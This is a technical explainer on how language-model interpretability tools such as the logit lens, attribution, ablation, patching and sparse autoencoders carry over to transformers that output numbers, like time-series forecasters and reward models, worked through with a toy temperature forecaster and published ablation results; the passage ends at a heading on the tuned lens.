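# Using language-model interpretability tools on models that output numbers: which assumptions fail

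## What the tools assume, and what changes when the output is a number

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the goal as translating that computation into algorithms a person can understand. Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, and in particular language models. These models score every word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary, and researchers developed the field's standard tools on models with this kind of output.

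Many transformers output one or more real numbers instead of words. Some forecast electricity demand or server load, while others predict a missing column in a table, grade a chatbot's answers, or steer robot arms. Researchers have started to apply language-model interpretability tools to these networks, and they disagree about how well this works. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tools. Each has a step that uses a vocabulary, but that step ranges from nearly the whole method in one tool to only the last line of the calculation in another.

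### The transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one such vector at every position in the text. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer an attention block, which consists of several attention heads working side by side, carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites what was there. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, so the final state is a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out as

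h_final = h_0 + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + (attention 2 + MLP 2) + … 

where h_0 is the vector the position started with. The running total is the residual stream. Anything that adds a vector to it, whether a single attention head, a whole attention block or an MLP, is a component.

The output head converts the last state of the residual stream into the model's output. In a language model the head is a matrix, the unembedding, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the state by this matrix gives one number per token, the token's logit. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

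p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … )

One complication is a normalisation step just before the head, which rescales the vector by a factor that depends on the vector itself. Researchers usually hold this factor fixed at its value for the given input, which keeps the sum intact.

### Five tools

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka separate methods that only observe a network from methods that change something inside it and measure the effect. The first group includes the logit lens and direct attribution, and the second includes ablation and activation patching. Sparse autoencoders can be used either way.

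The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applies a model's unembedding matrix to the states of earlier layers. Normally the model applies this matrix only to the last layer's state. The lens multiplies the state after layer 12, or layer 33, by the same matrix and lists the tokens that score highest. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, GPT-2's early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", the top guess was "million" at one stage, and later layers settled on a comma, but the true next word was "billion". Anyone who reads English can judge these guesses, which accounts for much of the lens's appeal.

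Direct attribution splits the output among the components. The final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so a logit is also a sum. If u is the row of the unembedding for "Paris", the "Paris" logit is u·h_final, which equals u·h_0 plus one term u·(component output) for each component. Each term is that component's direct contribution, which excludes its effects through later components. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) bases the method on this linearity and uses its common name in language-model work, direct logit attribution.

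Ablation removes a component and measures how the output changes. A researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with the value it had on a different input, then lets the rest of the network run. Barez and colleagues write the effect as M(original run) − M(altered run), where M is any single number computed from the output. For a language model, M is often the logit of the correct token or the difference between that logit and another token's, and this is the only part of the procedure that involves words.

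Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that teaches the technique to non-experts, explains it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but substitutes the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one position. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried enough of what distinguishes the two prompts to change the answer. A full study repeats this over many layers, positions and prompt pairs. Each substitution needs a separate run, so researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the metric M.

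A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of fixed directions, f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …, plus a constant. There are several times as many of these directions, called features, as the stream has dimensions, but on any one input nearly all the coefficients f are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and either penalises large coefficients or allows only a set number of them to be active. Features get their labels after training, when a researcher or another language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and describes it in words.

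### A forecaster small enough to check by hand

Suppose a transformer forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature in degrees Celsius, and suppose its residual stream is only two numbers wide. Its head is y = w·h + b, with w = (2, −1) and b = 10. The vector w is the readout direction. For one particular input the stream starts at (0, 0) and three components add to it in turn:

- A adds (3, 1)
- B adds (1, 4)
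- C adds (0, −2)

The final state is (4, 3), and the forecast is 2×4 − 1×3 + 10 = 15 degrees. There is no normalisation step, and the starting state is zero, so every part of the forecast comes from A, B, C or the constant b.

Even this toy differs greatly from a language model in how little of the state can be recovered from the output. The state (5, 5) also gives 15 degrees, as does any state reached from (4, 3) by adding a multiple of (1, 2). These changes, which make up the head's null space, leave the output unchanged. GPT-2's head computes 50,257 outputs from a vector with 1,600 entries, which, normalisation aside, is in general more than enough to reconstruct the vector. With a single-output head and a stream 4,096 wide, the state can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the output.

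### What the tools take for granted

Five properties of language models do quiet work in these methods, and none of them belongs to transformers in general.

The tools assume that every output dimension has a readable name. In a language model, each row of the unembedding corresponds to a token that a person can read. The temperature forecaster has only one output dimension, "temperature", so a reading taken at any layer is a number of degrees. A person can look at a token like "million" and judge whether it is a reasonable early guess or an accident of applying the head too soon, but can't judge this from a temperature alone. A head that forecasts the next 64 hours has 64 output dimensions, each named for an hour. It predicts a temperature for every hour, whereas tokens are alternatives for a single position.

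Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(z_i − z_j). But adding 3 to the output of the temperature forecaster raises the forecast by three degrees. The absolute value of the output now matters, and so does the constant b, which supplies 10 of the 15 degrees even though no component produced it.

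Reward models fall in between. A reward model is a network, usually a converted language model, that gives a chatbot's answer a single score, called a reward, as a stand-in for human preference. In *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing such models, Nadaf (2026) notes that they learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)), where r_1 and r_2 are the two rewards. This is a softmax, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and the zero point of a reward is as arbitrary as that of a logit. But the difference that matters is between rewards from two runs of the model, whereas in a language model it is between two logits from the same run.

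In one run, a language model's softmax gives a probability for every token, and a researcher can follow how spread out the distribution is at each layer, though the probabilities may not be well founded. A single number such as "15 degrees" includes no measure of confidence. Some numeric heads do output a range or a distribution, but that confidence depends on the head as well as on the network beneath it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) trained several kinds of head on the internal representations of the same pretrained forecasters. Heads that output a Gaussian distribution were under-confident, and in most cases the alternatives did better. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found systematic miscalibration across current forecasters, meaning, for instance, that intervals labelled 90% do not contain the outcome 90% of the time. A claim about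 where in the residual stream a forecaster's uncertainty is represented therefore has to specify which head converted the internal state into a range or distribution.

Researchers can contrast a language model's right answer with a wrong one. "Paris" and "Rome" are separate tokens, so the difference between their logits is a natural score. A temperature forecast has no such pair. If the model predicts 15 degrees and the actual temperature is 17, every number except 17 is wrong, but 16.9 is hardly wrong at all, so there is no single wrong answer to compare with 17. A reward model also lacks a specific wrong output, but its preference pairs supply a better and a worse input, which Nadaf counts as an advantage over language models.

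The tools assume that inputs are discrete units with a meaning. Swapping the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower changes one fact and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, and SAE features are labeled by reading text. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) notes that text consists of symbols from a finite vocabulary with explicit meanings, while a series of measurements is continuous, and the meaning of a value depends on its scale and on physical time. A stretch of 32 hourly temperatures, unlike a word, has no explicit meaning and no obvious counterpart to swap in.

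### Kinds of numeric head

How much of this fails depends on the model's output head. A numeric head, broadly, is any output head that produces numbers where a language model produces logits over words. These heads vary most among time series foundation models, which train on large collections of series and then forecast new ones without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* sorts the probabilistic ones into four families, by whether the head outputs distribution parameters, bins, quantiles or samples. The list below covers these four families, plus reward models and plain point forecasts.

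| Head | What it puts out | Usual training objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scalar | One score for a whole text | Preference between paired answers | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
| Block of future values | The next stretch of the series | Squared error | TimesFM |
| Quantiles | Thresholds the outcome should stay below with set probabilities | Pinball loss | Chronos-Bolt |
| Distribution parameters | Centres, widths and weights of probability curves | Likelihood of the true value | Toto 1.0, Moirai 1.x |
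| Bins | Logits over intervals of the number line | Cross-entropy, as in language models | Chronos-T5 |
| Denoising velocity | The direction in which to move a noisy draft | Flow matching | Sundial, some robot-control models |

A scalar head does the same calculation as the temperature example, but with a larger vector. The Skywork reward model computes its reward as r = w·h + b, where w is the readout direction, and its residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. A model that predicts a block of future values does the same calculation with a separate readout direction for each future step.

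Chronos-Bolt returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, each of which is still a value on the temperature scale. The pinball loss that trains them weights errors unevenly. For the 90th percentile, an outcome one degree above the predicted value adds nine times as much loss as an outcome one degree below, so training pushes the prediction up until about nine outcomes in ten fall under it.

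Distribution parameters are less directly related to the forecast. The head of Toto 1.0 outputs the parameters of a mixture of Student-t curves, which resemble bell curves with fatter tails. The centre of a curve is a temperature, but its weight in the mixture is not, and the forecast is a nonlinear function of all the parameters.

A model that predicts bins has most of the output machinery of a language model. Chronos-T5, the forecaster that Mishra examines in *Dissecting Chronos* (2026), divides the number line into 4,096 intervals and scores them with a softmax. These intervals are its vocabulary, and each logit corresponds to one of them, such as "between 14.9 and 15.0" once the scaling is undone. Unlike tokens, the bins have an order, so a guess one bin off is nearly correct.

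A denoising head is the least familiar kind of output head. According to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), Sundial learns to map Gaussian noise to forecasts. In flow matching generally, the network receives a noisy draft and returns a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which each number in the draft should change. The software changes the draft slightly according to the velocity, then runs the network again, and repeats this for several rounds, so the final sample is built up from several network outputs. Some robot-control models generate motor commands this way.

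The output head can change between versions of a model. The original Chronos uses bins, while Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 use quantiles. Moirai moved from distribution parameters to quantiles with version 2.0. TimesFM appears above as a point forecaster because Bao and colleagues list squared error as its training loss, but version 2.5 also returns nine quantiles. *Toto 2.0* (2026) introduces a successor family to Toto 1.0. Lens results or attribution scores from one version may not hold for the next.

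### Numbers going in and numbers coming out

A network can differ from a language model by having real-valued inputs, real-valued outputs, or both. Skywork's reward model takes in text and outputs a number. The forecaster in *Baguan-TS* (2026) takes in a real-valued series, rescaled to mean zero and unit variance, and ends in a softmax over 5,000 bins between −10 and 10. TimesFM has real-valued inputs and outputs, and groups its input into patches of 32 consecutive values. Chronos-T5 uses bins for both input and output, rounding every incoming value to a bin before the first layer.

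Four of the assumptions concern the output: its components have readable names, a shift common to all of them doesn't matter, a measure of confidence comes with it, and there is a pair of rival answers to compare. These assumptions matter most for the lens, for direct attribution, and for choosing M in ablation and patching. The assumption that inputs are discrete and meaningful matters for constructing the two prompts in a patching experiment and for labelling SAE features. Someone who trains an SAE on a reward model can still read the texts that activate a feature, but with TimesFM they would be looking at line charts.

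Many forecasting models normalise each series before the first layer and reverse this after the output head, so the network works in units such as standard deviations from the recent average. This makes internal states harder to interpret, because the same state can correspond to 15 degrees for one town and 30 for another.

### Three published verdicts

Mishra trained SAEs on Chronos-T5, removed their features one at a time, and concluded that mechanistic interpretability "transfers effectively" to time series foundation models. Nadaf wrote that replacing the unembedding with a scalar head "silently breaks each primitive", meaning each of the standard tools. Bao and colleagues removed attention heads and whole layers from several forecasting models and called these models "a wholly different setting from LLMs".

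The three are less opposed than they sound, because they concern different models and different parts of them. Mishra tested only Chronos-T5, whose output is still a softmax over a finite list, and describes the bins as convenient for the analysis, so the results are weak evidence about TimesFM and almost no evidence about a reward model. Nadaf's objection, which concerns the output side, is right about the lens and direct attribution, since both do little more than multiply by the unembedding. The objection seems too strong for ablation and patching, where only M has to change, and for SAEs, which can be trained without reference to the head. Nadaf also argues that reward models are easier in several respects, with only one number to explain and a readout direction fixed by the model itself.

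On the input side, Bao and colleagues argue that attention heads in forecasters compare stretches of the series with one another and average over the similar ones, much like kernel regression, a classical smoothing method. They still ablated components much as language-model researchers do, and scored the result by how much the forecasts changed or worsened.

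## Choosing what to measure in place of the logit difference

Ablation and patching both compare a number M between the original run and the altered one. For language models, the logit difference is a good default. Numeric output heads have no such default, and the choice of M can reverse a conclusion. When Bao and colleagues removed 29% of the attention heads from the forecaster Toto, one standard measure of error rose by about 4% and another fell by 38%.

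### Why the logit difference works for language models

In a well-studied test sentence, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The next word should be "Mary". Researchers score an intervention on this sentence by how much it changes logit(Mary) − logit(John). When several scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this one most in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

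A constant added to every logit cancels in the logit difference, as it does in the softmax. Some components raise the logits of all names equally wherever a name would be grammatical. Their effects on Mary and John also cancel, so the difference reflects only components that raise one name's logit more than the other's.

The logit difference is also linear in the final state of the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, it equals (u_Mary − u_John)·h_final, where u_Mary and u_John are rows of the unembedding, so a component that adds 1 to the difference does so whatever the other components add. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two measures by patching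 MLPs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, as the model recalled facts. The relative weight of the subject's last token was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. Probability can also miss components that suppress the right answer, which is one reason *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference.

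Choosing "Mary" and "John" as the two tokens to compare also determines what the experiment measures. If the comparison were between "Mary" and "the", the same patch would measure whether the model predicts a name at all.

An intervention that only damages the model can look like a recovery, because it pushes all logits closer together and so raises the logit difference if the model was favouring the wrong name. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest also checking the individual logits. For questions about the output as a whole, they recommend the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and grows with any change, good or bad.

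The choice of measure depends on the model's output head, not on whether the question is about numbers. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, gave four language models short Python functions whose comments or names contradicted the code. Each function had two expected results, one implied by the code and one by the misleading text, and the researchers measured how patching shifted the model's preference between them. The logit difference suits this case because the model writes its answer in tokens.

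### What a single number lacks

Subtracting the temperature forecaster's output on one run from its output on another removes the constant b, since both forecasts contain it. But a component that raises every forecast by the same amount does not drop out, whereas one that raises every logit by the same amount does drop out of the logit difference.

Linearity survives as long as the head is linear and M is the output itself. It disappears once M is an error.

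The rival answer in a logit difference is harder to replace. If a model forecasts temperature for many hours at once, the researcher can subtract the midnight forecast from the noon forecast. With a linear head, the result equals (w_noon − w_midnight)·h plus a constant, so it has the same form as a logit difference, and the contribution of a component that warms every hour equally cancels. This measures the daily swing, so the researcher has to decide to study that. If the model has only one output, a single run gives no second value to subtract.

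The size of a change in a numeric output also depends on its units. A change of 2 in a logit difference multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 7.4 in any language model, but a change of 2 in a forecast could be trivial or disastrous. An error of 2 degrees Celsius is 3.6 degrees Fahrenheit, so converting the units raises the squared error from 4 to almost 13. Reward models have less of this problem because the gap between two rewards is a log-odds under the Bradley–Terry formula. A change of 2 in that gap also multiplies the odds by about 7.4, provided the researcher makes the same intervention in both runs.

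If a forecaster normalises each series, its forecast in real units is μ + s·z, where z is the network's output and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation, which the software computes from the input. An ablation that lowers z by 0.4 lowers the forecast by 2 degrees in an inland town where s is 5, and by 0.4 degrees on an island where s is 1. On a single series, components rank the same whether their effects are measured in degrees or in z. When effects are averaged over many series, measuring in degrees gives the town five times the island's weight, while measuring in z weights them equally. Patching uses two inputs, which usually have different μ and s, so their forecasts can differ by several degrees even if z is identical.

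Models differ in how they compute μ and s. Toto, introduced in *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025), computes them for each block of the series from that block and everything before it. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues note that TimesFM used only the first block, which can work poorly when the statistics of a series change over time. Any report of an effect "in normalised units" should therefore include how μ and s were computed.

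### Did the output change, or did it get worse?

Suppose the actual noon temperature is 16 degrees. The forecaster's three components contributed 5 degrees (A), −2 degrees (B) and 2 degrees (C). The table shows the effect of removing B, C or both. Each change is the value in the altered run minus the value in the original run, so a positive change in error means a worse forecast. The formula from Barez and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order.

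| Removed | Forecast | Change in forecast | Squared error | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | | 1 | |
| B | 17 | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 13 | −2 | 9 | +8 |
| B and C | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Effects on the forecast add up. One removal changes the forecast by +2 and the other by −2, and removing both changes it by 0. This doesn't hold for the error, since removing C alone raises the error by 8 and removing B alone leaves it unchanged, yet removing both also leaves it unchanged.

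The algebra is short. Let e be the original error, forecast minus truth, and let δ be the change that a removal makes to the forecast. The squared error changes by

(e + δ)² − e² = 2eδ + δ²

With e = −1, this is −4 + 4 = 0 for B and 4 + 4 = 8 for C. Removing both adds a cross term, 2·δ_B·δ_C, which is −8 here. Over a large test set the cross term averages out only if the two components' effects are uncorrelated. Absolute error has the same problem: the three removals change it by 0, +2 and 0. (In a deep network later components also react to a removal, so even effects on the output add up exactly only for direct contributions.)

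The scores also depend on the actual temperature, which is outside the network. If it had been 14, the score for removing B would have been 8 and the score for removing C would have been 0, even though every internal state would have been the same.

So a zero change in error is weak evidence that a component does nothing, or that a model ignores an input that was removed. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, withheld auxiliary series from several forecasters and measured the change in error. In most cases the error hardly changed or fell. The extra series therefore seldom helped, but the models may still have used them.

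If removing a component improves a forecast, the component was not necessarily doing harm, so this result is also ambiguous. The squared error falls whenever the removal moves the forecast towards the truth by less than twice the original error. If small disturbances push the forecast in random directions, about half will improve it. A lower average error over many forecasts is better evidence that the component does harm.

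### Measures of change

The signed change in the output is the closest equivalent to the logit difference. It shows the direction of an effect, has the same units as the output, and doesn't require knowing the correct output. However, positive and negative changes can cancel when averaged. If a component adds 2 degrees on sunny days and subtracts 2 on cloudy ones, its average effect can be zero, so a study of whether a component matters at all should average the absolute change instead.

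For a forecast of many steps, the distance between the original forecast and the altered one, such as the root mean squared difference, can take the place of the KL divergence. The two are closely related when both forecasts are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, because the KL divergence is then (difference in means)² / (2σ²).

Rank correlation compares the shapes of two forecasts and ignores their level and scale. Bao and colleagues used it to find out which layers a forecasting model can do without. They computed Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the rank orders of the values in two forecasts, over the first 64 steps of roughly 2,000 forecasts, and reported 1 − ρ. The result is 0 if the two forecasts rank the time steps in the same order and 2 if the order is reversed. A forecast that is 10 degrees too high throughout therefore scores 0. So does one that flattens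 12, 15, 18, 14 into 14.9, 15.0, 15.1, 14.95, which shrinks the swing from 6 degrees to 0.2. A constant forecast scores 1, because Bao and colleagues set ρ to zero in that case. Rank correlation suits questions about whether a seasonal pattern survives, but it would miss a component that sets the level.

A researcher who alters the input in a known way can check the response against the right one. Zhang and colleagues took real series, strengthened one feature such as the trend, and compared the change in the forecast, Δŷ, with the change in the target, Δy:

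Forecast-Change NRMSE = √( Σ(Δŷ − Δy)² / Σ(Δy)² )

The score is 0 if the change in the forecast matches the change in the true value, and 1 if the forecast doesn't change at all. If the true value goes up by 4 degrees and the forecast by 3, the score is 0.25. Errors common to both forecasts cancel, much as a shared constant does in a logit difference.

Responding correctly and forecasting accurately turned out to be partly separate abilities. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the forecaster Chronos-2 to lower this score alone, the score fell by 20.79% on held-out series, but ordinary forecast error rose by 11.83%. Training it to lower both reduced the score by 20.40% and the error by 3.80%, so the two objectives don't have to conflict. The score can be computed only when the true change is known, as it is when a researcher steepens a trend but not when comparing two unrelated series.

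### Measures of error

The many error measures used in forecasting differ in how they treat large misses, large-valued series and uncertainty. The ablation results below include five of them.

- **MASE**, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the absolute error on each series by the average error of a simple rule on that series' past. The rule repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*, the documentation of a forecasting library, warns that MASE is undefined for constant series and suits series with many zeros poorly.
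- **NRMSE**, the normalised root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared error, divided by the average observed value in the version that *ProbTS* (2023) uses. It has a different denominator from the Forecast-Change NRMSE.
- **sMAPE**, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, averages 2·|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|). No single time step can contribute more than 2.
- **CRPS**, the continuous ranked probability score, grades a whole forecast distribution. *Zeus* (2026) writes it as the integral of twice the pinball loss over all quantile levels from 0 to 1, and in practice researchers average over nine levels. For a forecast that is a single value, the integral equals the absolute error.
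- **MSIS**, the mean scaled interval score, grades a prediction interval. In the formula on *metrics*, an R documentation page, it is the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside, and the software divides the total by the same seasonal error as in MASE. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each degree outside costs as much as 40 degrees of extra width.

Only CRPS and MSIS respond to a change in confidence. Suppose the forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 13, 15 and 17 degrees, and an ablation widens them to 10, 15 and 20. The median is still 15 and its error is still 1, but twice the pinball loss, averaged over the three levels, rises from 0.6 to 1.0.

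The choice between absolute and squared error also affects which forecast is best. According to AutoGluon, the median minimises absolute error and the mean minimises squared error. An ablation that shifts the mean of a skewed distribution but not its median will therefore change NRMSE, which uses squared error, but not MASE, which uses absolute error.

### One set of ablations, five measures

Bao and colleagues ran their heaviest ablations on *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a public benchmark of about 144,000 series in seven domains. It reports results for 97 splits, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast length. The researchers ranked attention heads by a property of the weights. In each selected layer, they removed as many heads as they could while keeping an error such as MASE within 1% of the original when they ablated only that layer. In some runs they also removed MLPs.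 The table shows the percentage change in each measure, and a positive number means a worse forecast.

| Model and parts removed | MASE | sMAPE | CRPS | NRMSE | MSIS | Splits with lower MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5, 28% of heads, 2 MLPs | +6.12 | +4.72 | +5.86 | +2.46 | +6.59 | 12 |
| Toto, 29% of heads | +3.54 | +2.73 | +3.60 | −38.00 | −24.64 | 30 |
| Toto, 29% of heads, 1 MLP | +8.54 | +5.77 | +8.73 | −28.24 | −15.27 | 13 |
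| Toto, 43% of heads | +10.10 | +6.36 | +9.97 | −8.19 | +8.24 | 14 |
| Chronos-Bolt, 28% of heads, 6 MLPs | +4.24 | +2.46 | +0.19 | −0.77 | −15.89 | 27 |
| Chronos-Bolt, 42% of heads, 6 MLPs | +10.71 | +6.18 | +6.42 | +1.81 | −9.75 | 11 |

The choice of measure hardly matters for TimesFM, since all five show a modest loss of performance, but it determines whether removing 29% of Toto's heads appears to help or hurt. With those heads removed, MASE fell on 30 of the 97 splits and rose by less than 5% on 41. Read literally, these counts leave 26 splits on which it rose by 5% or more.

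The metrics scale errors differently, but those differences don't match which metrics disagree. By the usual definitions, MASE and MSIS divide by the same per-series scale, yet one rose while the other fell. CRPS on this benchmark, as *t0* (2026) describes it, adds up the loss over a whole dataset and divides by the summed size of the targets, so a city's electricity demand outweighs a village's. NRMSE also scales by the size of the target, but it and CRPS moved in opposite directions.

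A change in the large misses would explain the results better, because NRMSE squares them and MSIS multiplies them by a penalty factor, whereas MASE and CRPS count them in proportion and sMAPE caps them. For example, a forecast might be off by 1 degree in nine hours out of ten and by 20 degrees in the other hour. If an ablation changes those errors to 2.2 and 10 degrees, the mean absolute error rises 3%, from 2.9 to 2.98, while the root mean squared error falls 41%, from 6.4 to 3.8. Removing heads from Toto may similarly have made typical forecasts slightly worse and the worst ones much better.

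This is plausible for Toto because the software makes each forecast by sampling from the output head's heavy-tailed mixture. Bao and colleagues drew 20 samples per forecast, few enough for one extreme draw to shift the mean or widen the interval while barely affecting the median. TimesFM 2.5 outputs quantiles without sampling, and its measures agree. But Chronos-Bolt also outputs quantiles, and its MSIS fell by 15.89% as its MASE rose, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. Chronos-Bolt's quantiles stop at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a 95% interval would require extrapolating beyond them.

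Averaging over splits could produce the same pattern. Suppose 96 splits have an error of 1 and one has an error of 100. An ablation raises the 96 small errors by 5% and cuts the large one to 40. The arithmetic mean falls by 28%, but the geometric mean rises by 4%. Bao and colleagues report geometric means for MASE and CRPS but do not specify the average for NRMSE and MSIS. If NRMSE is also a geometric mean, no single dataset can explain a 38% fall. A fall that large would require, for example, a 90% improvement on each of about 20 of the 97 splits, with the rest unchanged.

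The paper does not show which explanation is right. Its dataset-by-dataset charts cover only MASE, and its table has no error bars for the random sampling. Bao and colleagues note that a few datasets appear to dominate the results for another forecaster, Moirai 1.1. MASE also had an advantage if they used it to decide how many heads to remove. The results support the claim that removing heads slightly reduced Toto's typical accuracy, but not the claim that it made Toto 38% better.

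### Matching the measure to the question

It is safest to start by measuring the change in the output, and to compare the output with the true value only when the question is about accuracy. For questions about accuracy, using both a measure proportional to the error and one that squares it will reveal a case like Toto's. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores in any case, since this takes very little compute compared with running the model.

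| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which way does the component move the output, and how far? | Signed change in output | Cancels in averages |
| Does the component matter on these inputs? | Absolute change, or distance from the original forecast, in units of the series' own variability | Can't distinguish help from harm |
| Does it affect one pattern, such as the daily swing? | Difference between two time steps of the same forecast | The researcher must choose the steps |
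| Does the order of highs and lows survive? | Spearman distance | Misses level and size |
| Does the forecast follow a known change in the input? | Forecast-Change NRMSE | Requires the true change |
| Are typical forecasts worse without it? | MASE | Can miss a change in rare, large errors |
| Are large misses worse without it? | NRMSE | A few outliers can dominate |
| Is the forecast distribution worse without it? | CRPS | Mixes errors of position and of spread |

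## Reading a number out of intermediate layers

A lens shows what the output would have been if the network had stopped at an earlier layer. It takes little compute to run. On a single A100 processor, Nadaf needed about 5 seconds for a lens reading of one pair of answers, compared with about 30 minutes to patch every component. But a lens loses more of its usefulness than the other tools do when there are no decoded words to judge.

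### From a list of tokens to one number

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens from the running sum. After layer ℓ, the remaining layers still have updates to add to the state h_ℓ before the head turns it into logits. The lens sets all of those updates to zero:

logit lens = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the normalisation step just before it. With a single-output head the formula becomes

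numeric lens = w · Norm(h_ℓ) + b

The temperature forecaster has no normalisation step, so its readings are easy to work out. The lens gives 10 degrees at the start, 15 after component A, 13 after B and 15 after C. The first reading is the constant b. The second already equals the final forecast, so on a plot of readings by layer it would look as if A had produced the forecast and the rest of the network had added nothing useful.

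But the state after A is (3, 1), and the final state is (4, 3). They differ by (1, 2), which lies in the head's null space. An additional component that responded to the first coordinate would behave differently in the two states.

A language model's unembedding usually has no null space, so every direction in the stream affects the logits. A scalar head on a stream of width d is unaffected by d − 1 dimensions, and a head that outputs p values is unaffected by at least d − p. For example, if a model makes an hourly forecast for 64 hours from a stream of width 1,600, at least 1,536 dimensions have no effect on the output.

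A matching number is also easier to get by accident than a matching top token. Two unrelated tokens would rarely coincide unless both were very common words. But suppose the final forecasts in a test set and the readings at some early layer are unrelated, and both are normally distributed with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. They will still agree to within 1 degree about 11% of the time. A 32-layer model also offers many chances for a near match, because the reading can climb past the final value and then cross it again on the way back.

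If the readings at a layer rise and fall with the final outputs over several hundred series, chance is not a good explanation, and the answer is present along w at that layer. The readings don't show what the other d − 1 dimensions contain or whether later layers need that information.

People can often tell when the lens fails on a language model. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two open language models, the top lens token was often just the input token. The equivalent failure in a forecaster would be to repeat the last observed value, which could be harder to notice because it is a reasonable forecast.

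### Two kinds of normalisation

RMSNorm, a common form of the normalisation before the head, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The table shows the temperature forecaster with this step added, first dividing each state by its own root mean square, then dividing every state by the final state's root mean square.

| After | State | No normalisation | Own divisor | Final state's divisor |
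|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | (3, 1) | 15 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| B | (4, 5) | 13 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| C | (4, 3) | 15 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

(Software adds a tiny constant to the divisor, which is why the zero state gives 10 and not an error.)

With each state's own divisor, the match after A disappears. The head's output no longer depends on the state's length, so (0.03, 0.01) gives the same 12.2 degrees as (3, 1). Early states are often short, and normalisation scales them up to full length, so a weak signal in an early layer can produce as strong a reading as a finished answer. The number of hidden dimensions is still d − 1.

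The output is also bounded. A normalised vector has length at most √d, so w·Norm(h) can't exceed the length of w times √d in either direction. For this forecaster, readings must fall between 6.8 and 13.2 degrees (a real model with this step would learn larger weights). A lens reading from a meaningless state therefore still falls within the range of possible outputs, so we can't tell from its value that it is meaningless.

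Nadaf's library for reward models leaves out the final normalisation at intermediate layers. Early readings then stay close to b, and readings grow as the residual stream grows, which can look like the model gradually arriving at its output. The advantage of using the final state's divisor at every layer is that the change from one row to the next equals the contribution of the component between them. None of the three methods suits every purpose, but a plot of lens readings means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

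Many forecasting models also normalise their input, which can make an empty layer look informative. If b is near zero, an empty state gives z = 0, so the forecast μ + s·z is just μ, the series' recent average. For a town with a recent average of 15 degrees, a layer that contains no information yields a flat line at 15. A reader could mistake this for a cautious forecast that later layers make bolder. A zero state is easier to recognise in a language model because it gives every token the same logit, biases aside, and so a uniform distribution over 50,257 tokens.

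Plotting z instead of degrees shows an empty state as zero. A stricter control is to take the state from a different series and decode it with this series' μ and s. If the error hardly rises, the apparent accuracy came from μ and s, not from the layer.

### The tuned lens becomes a regression

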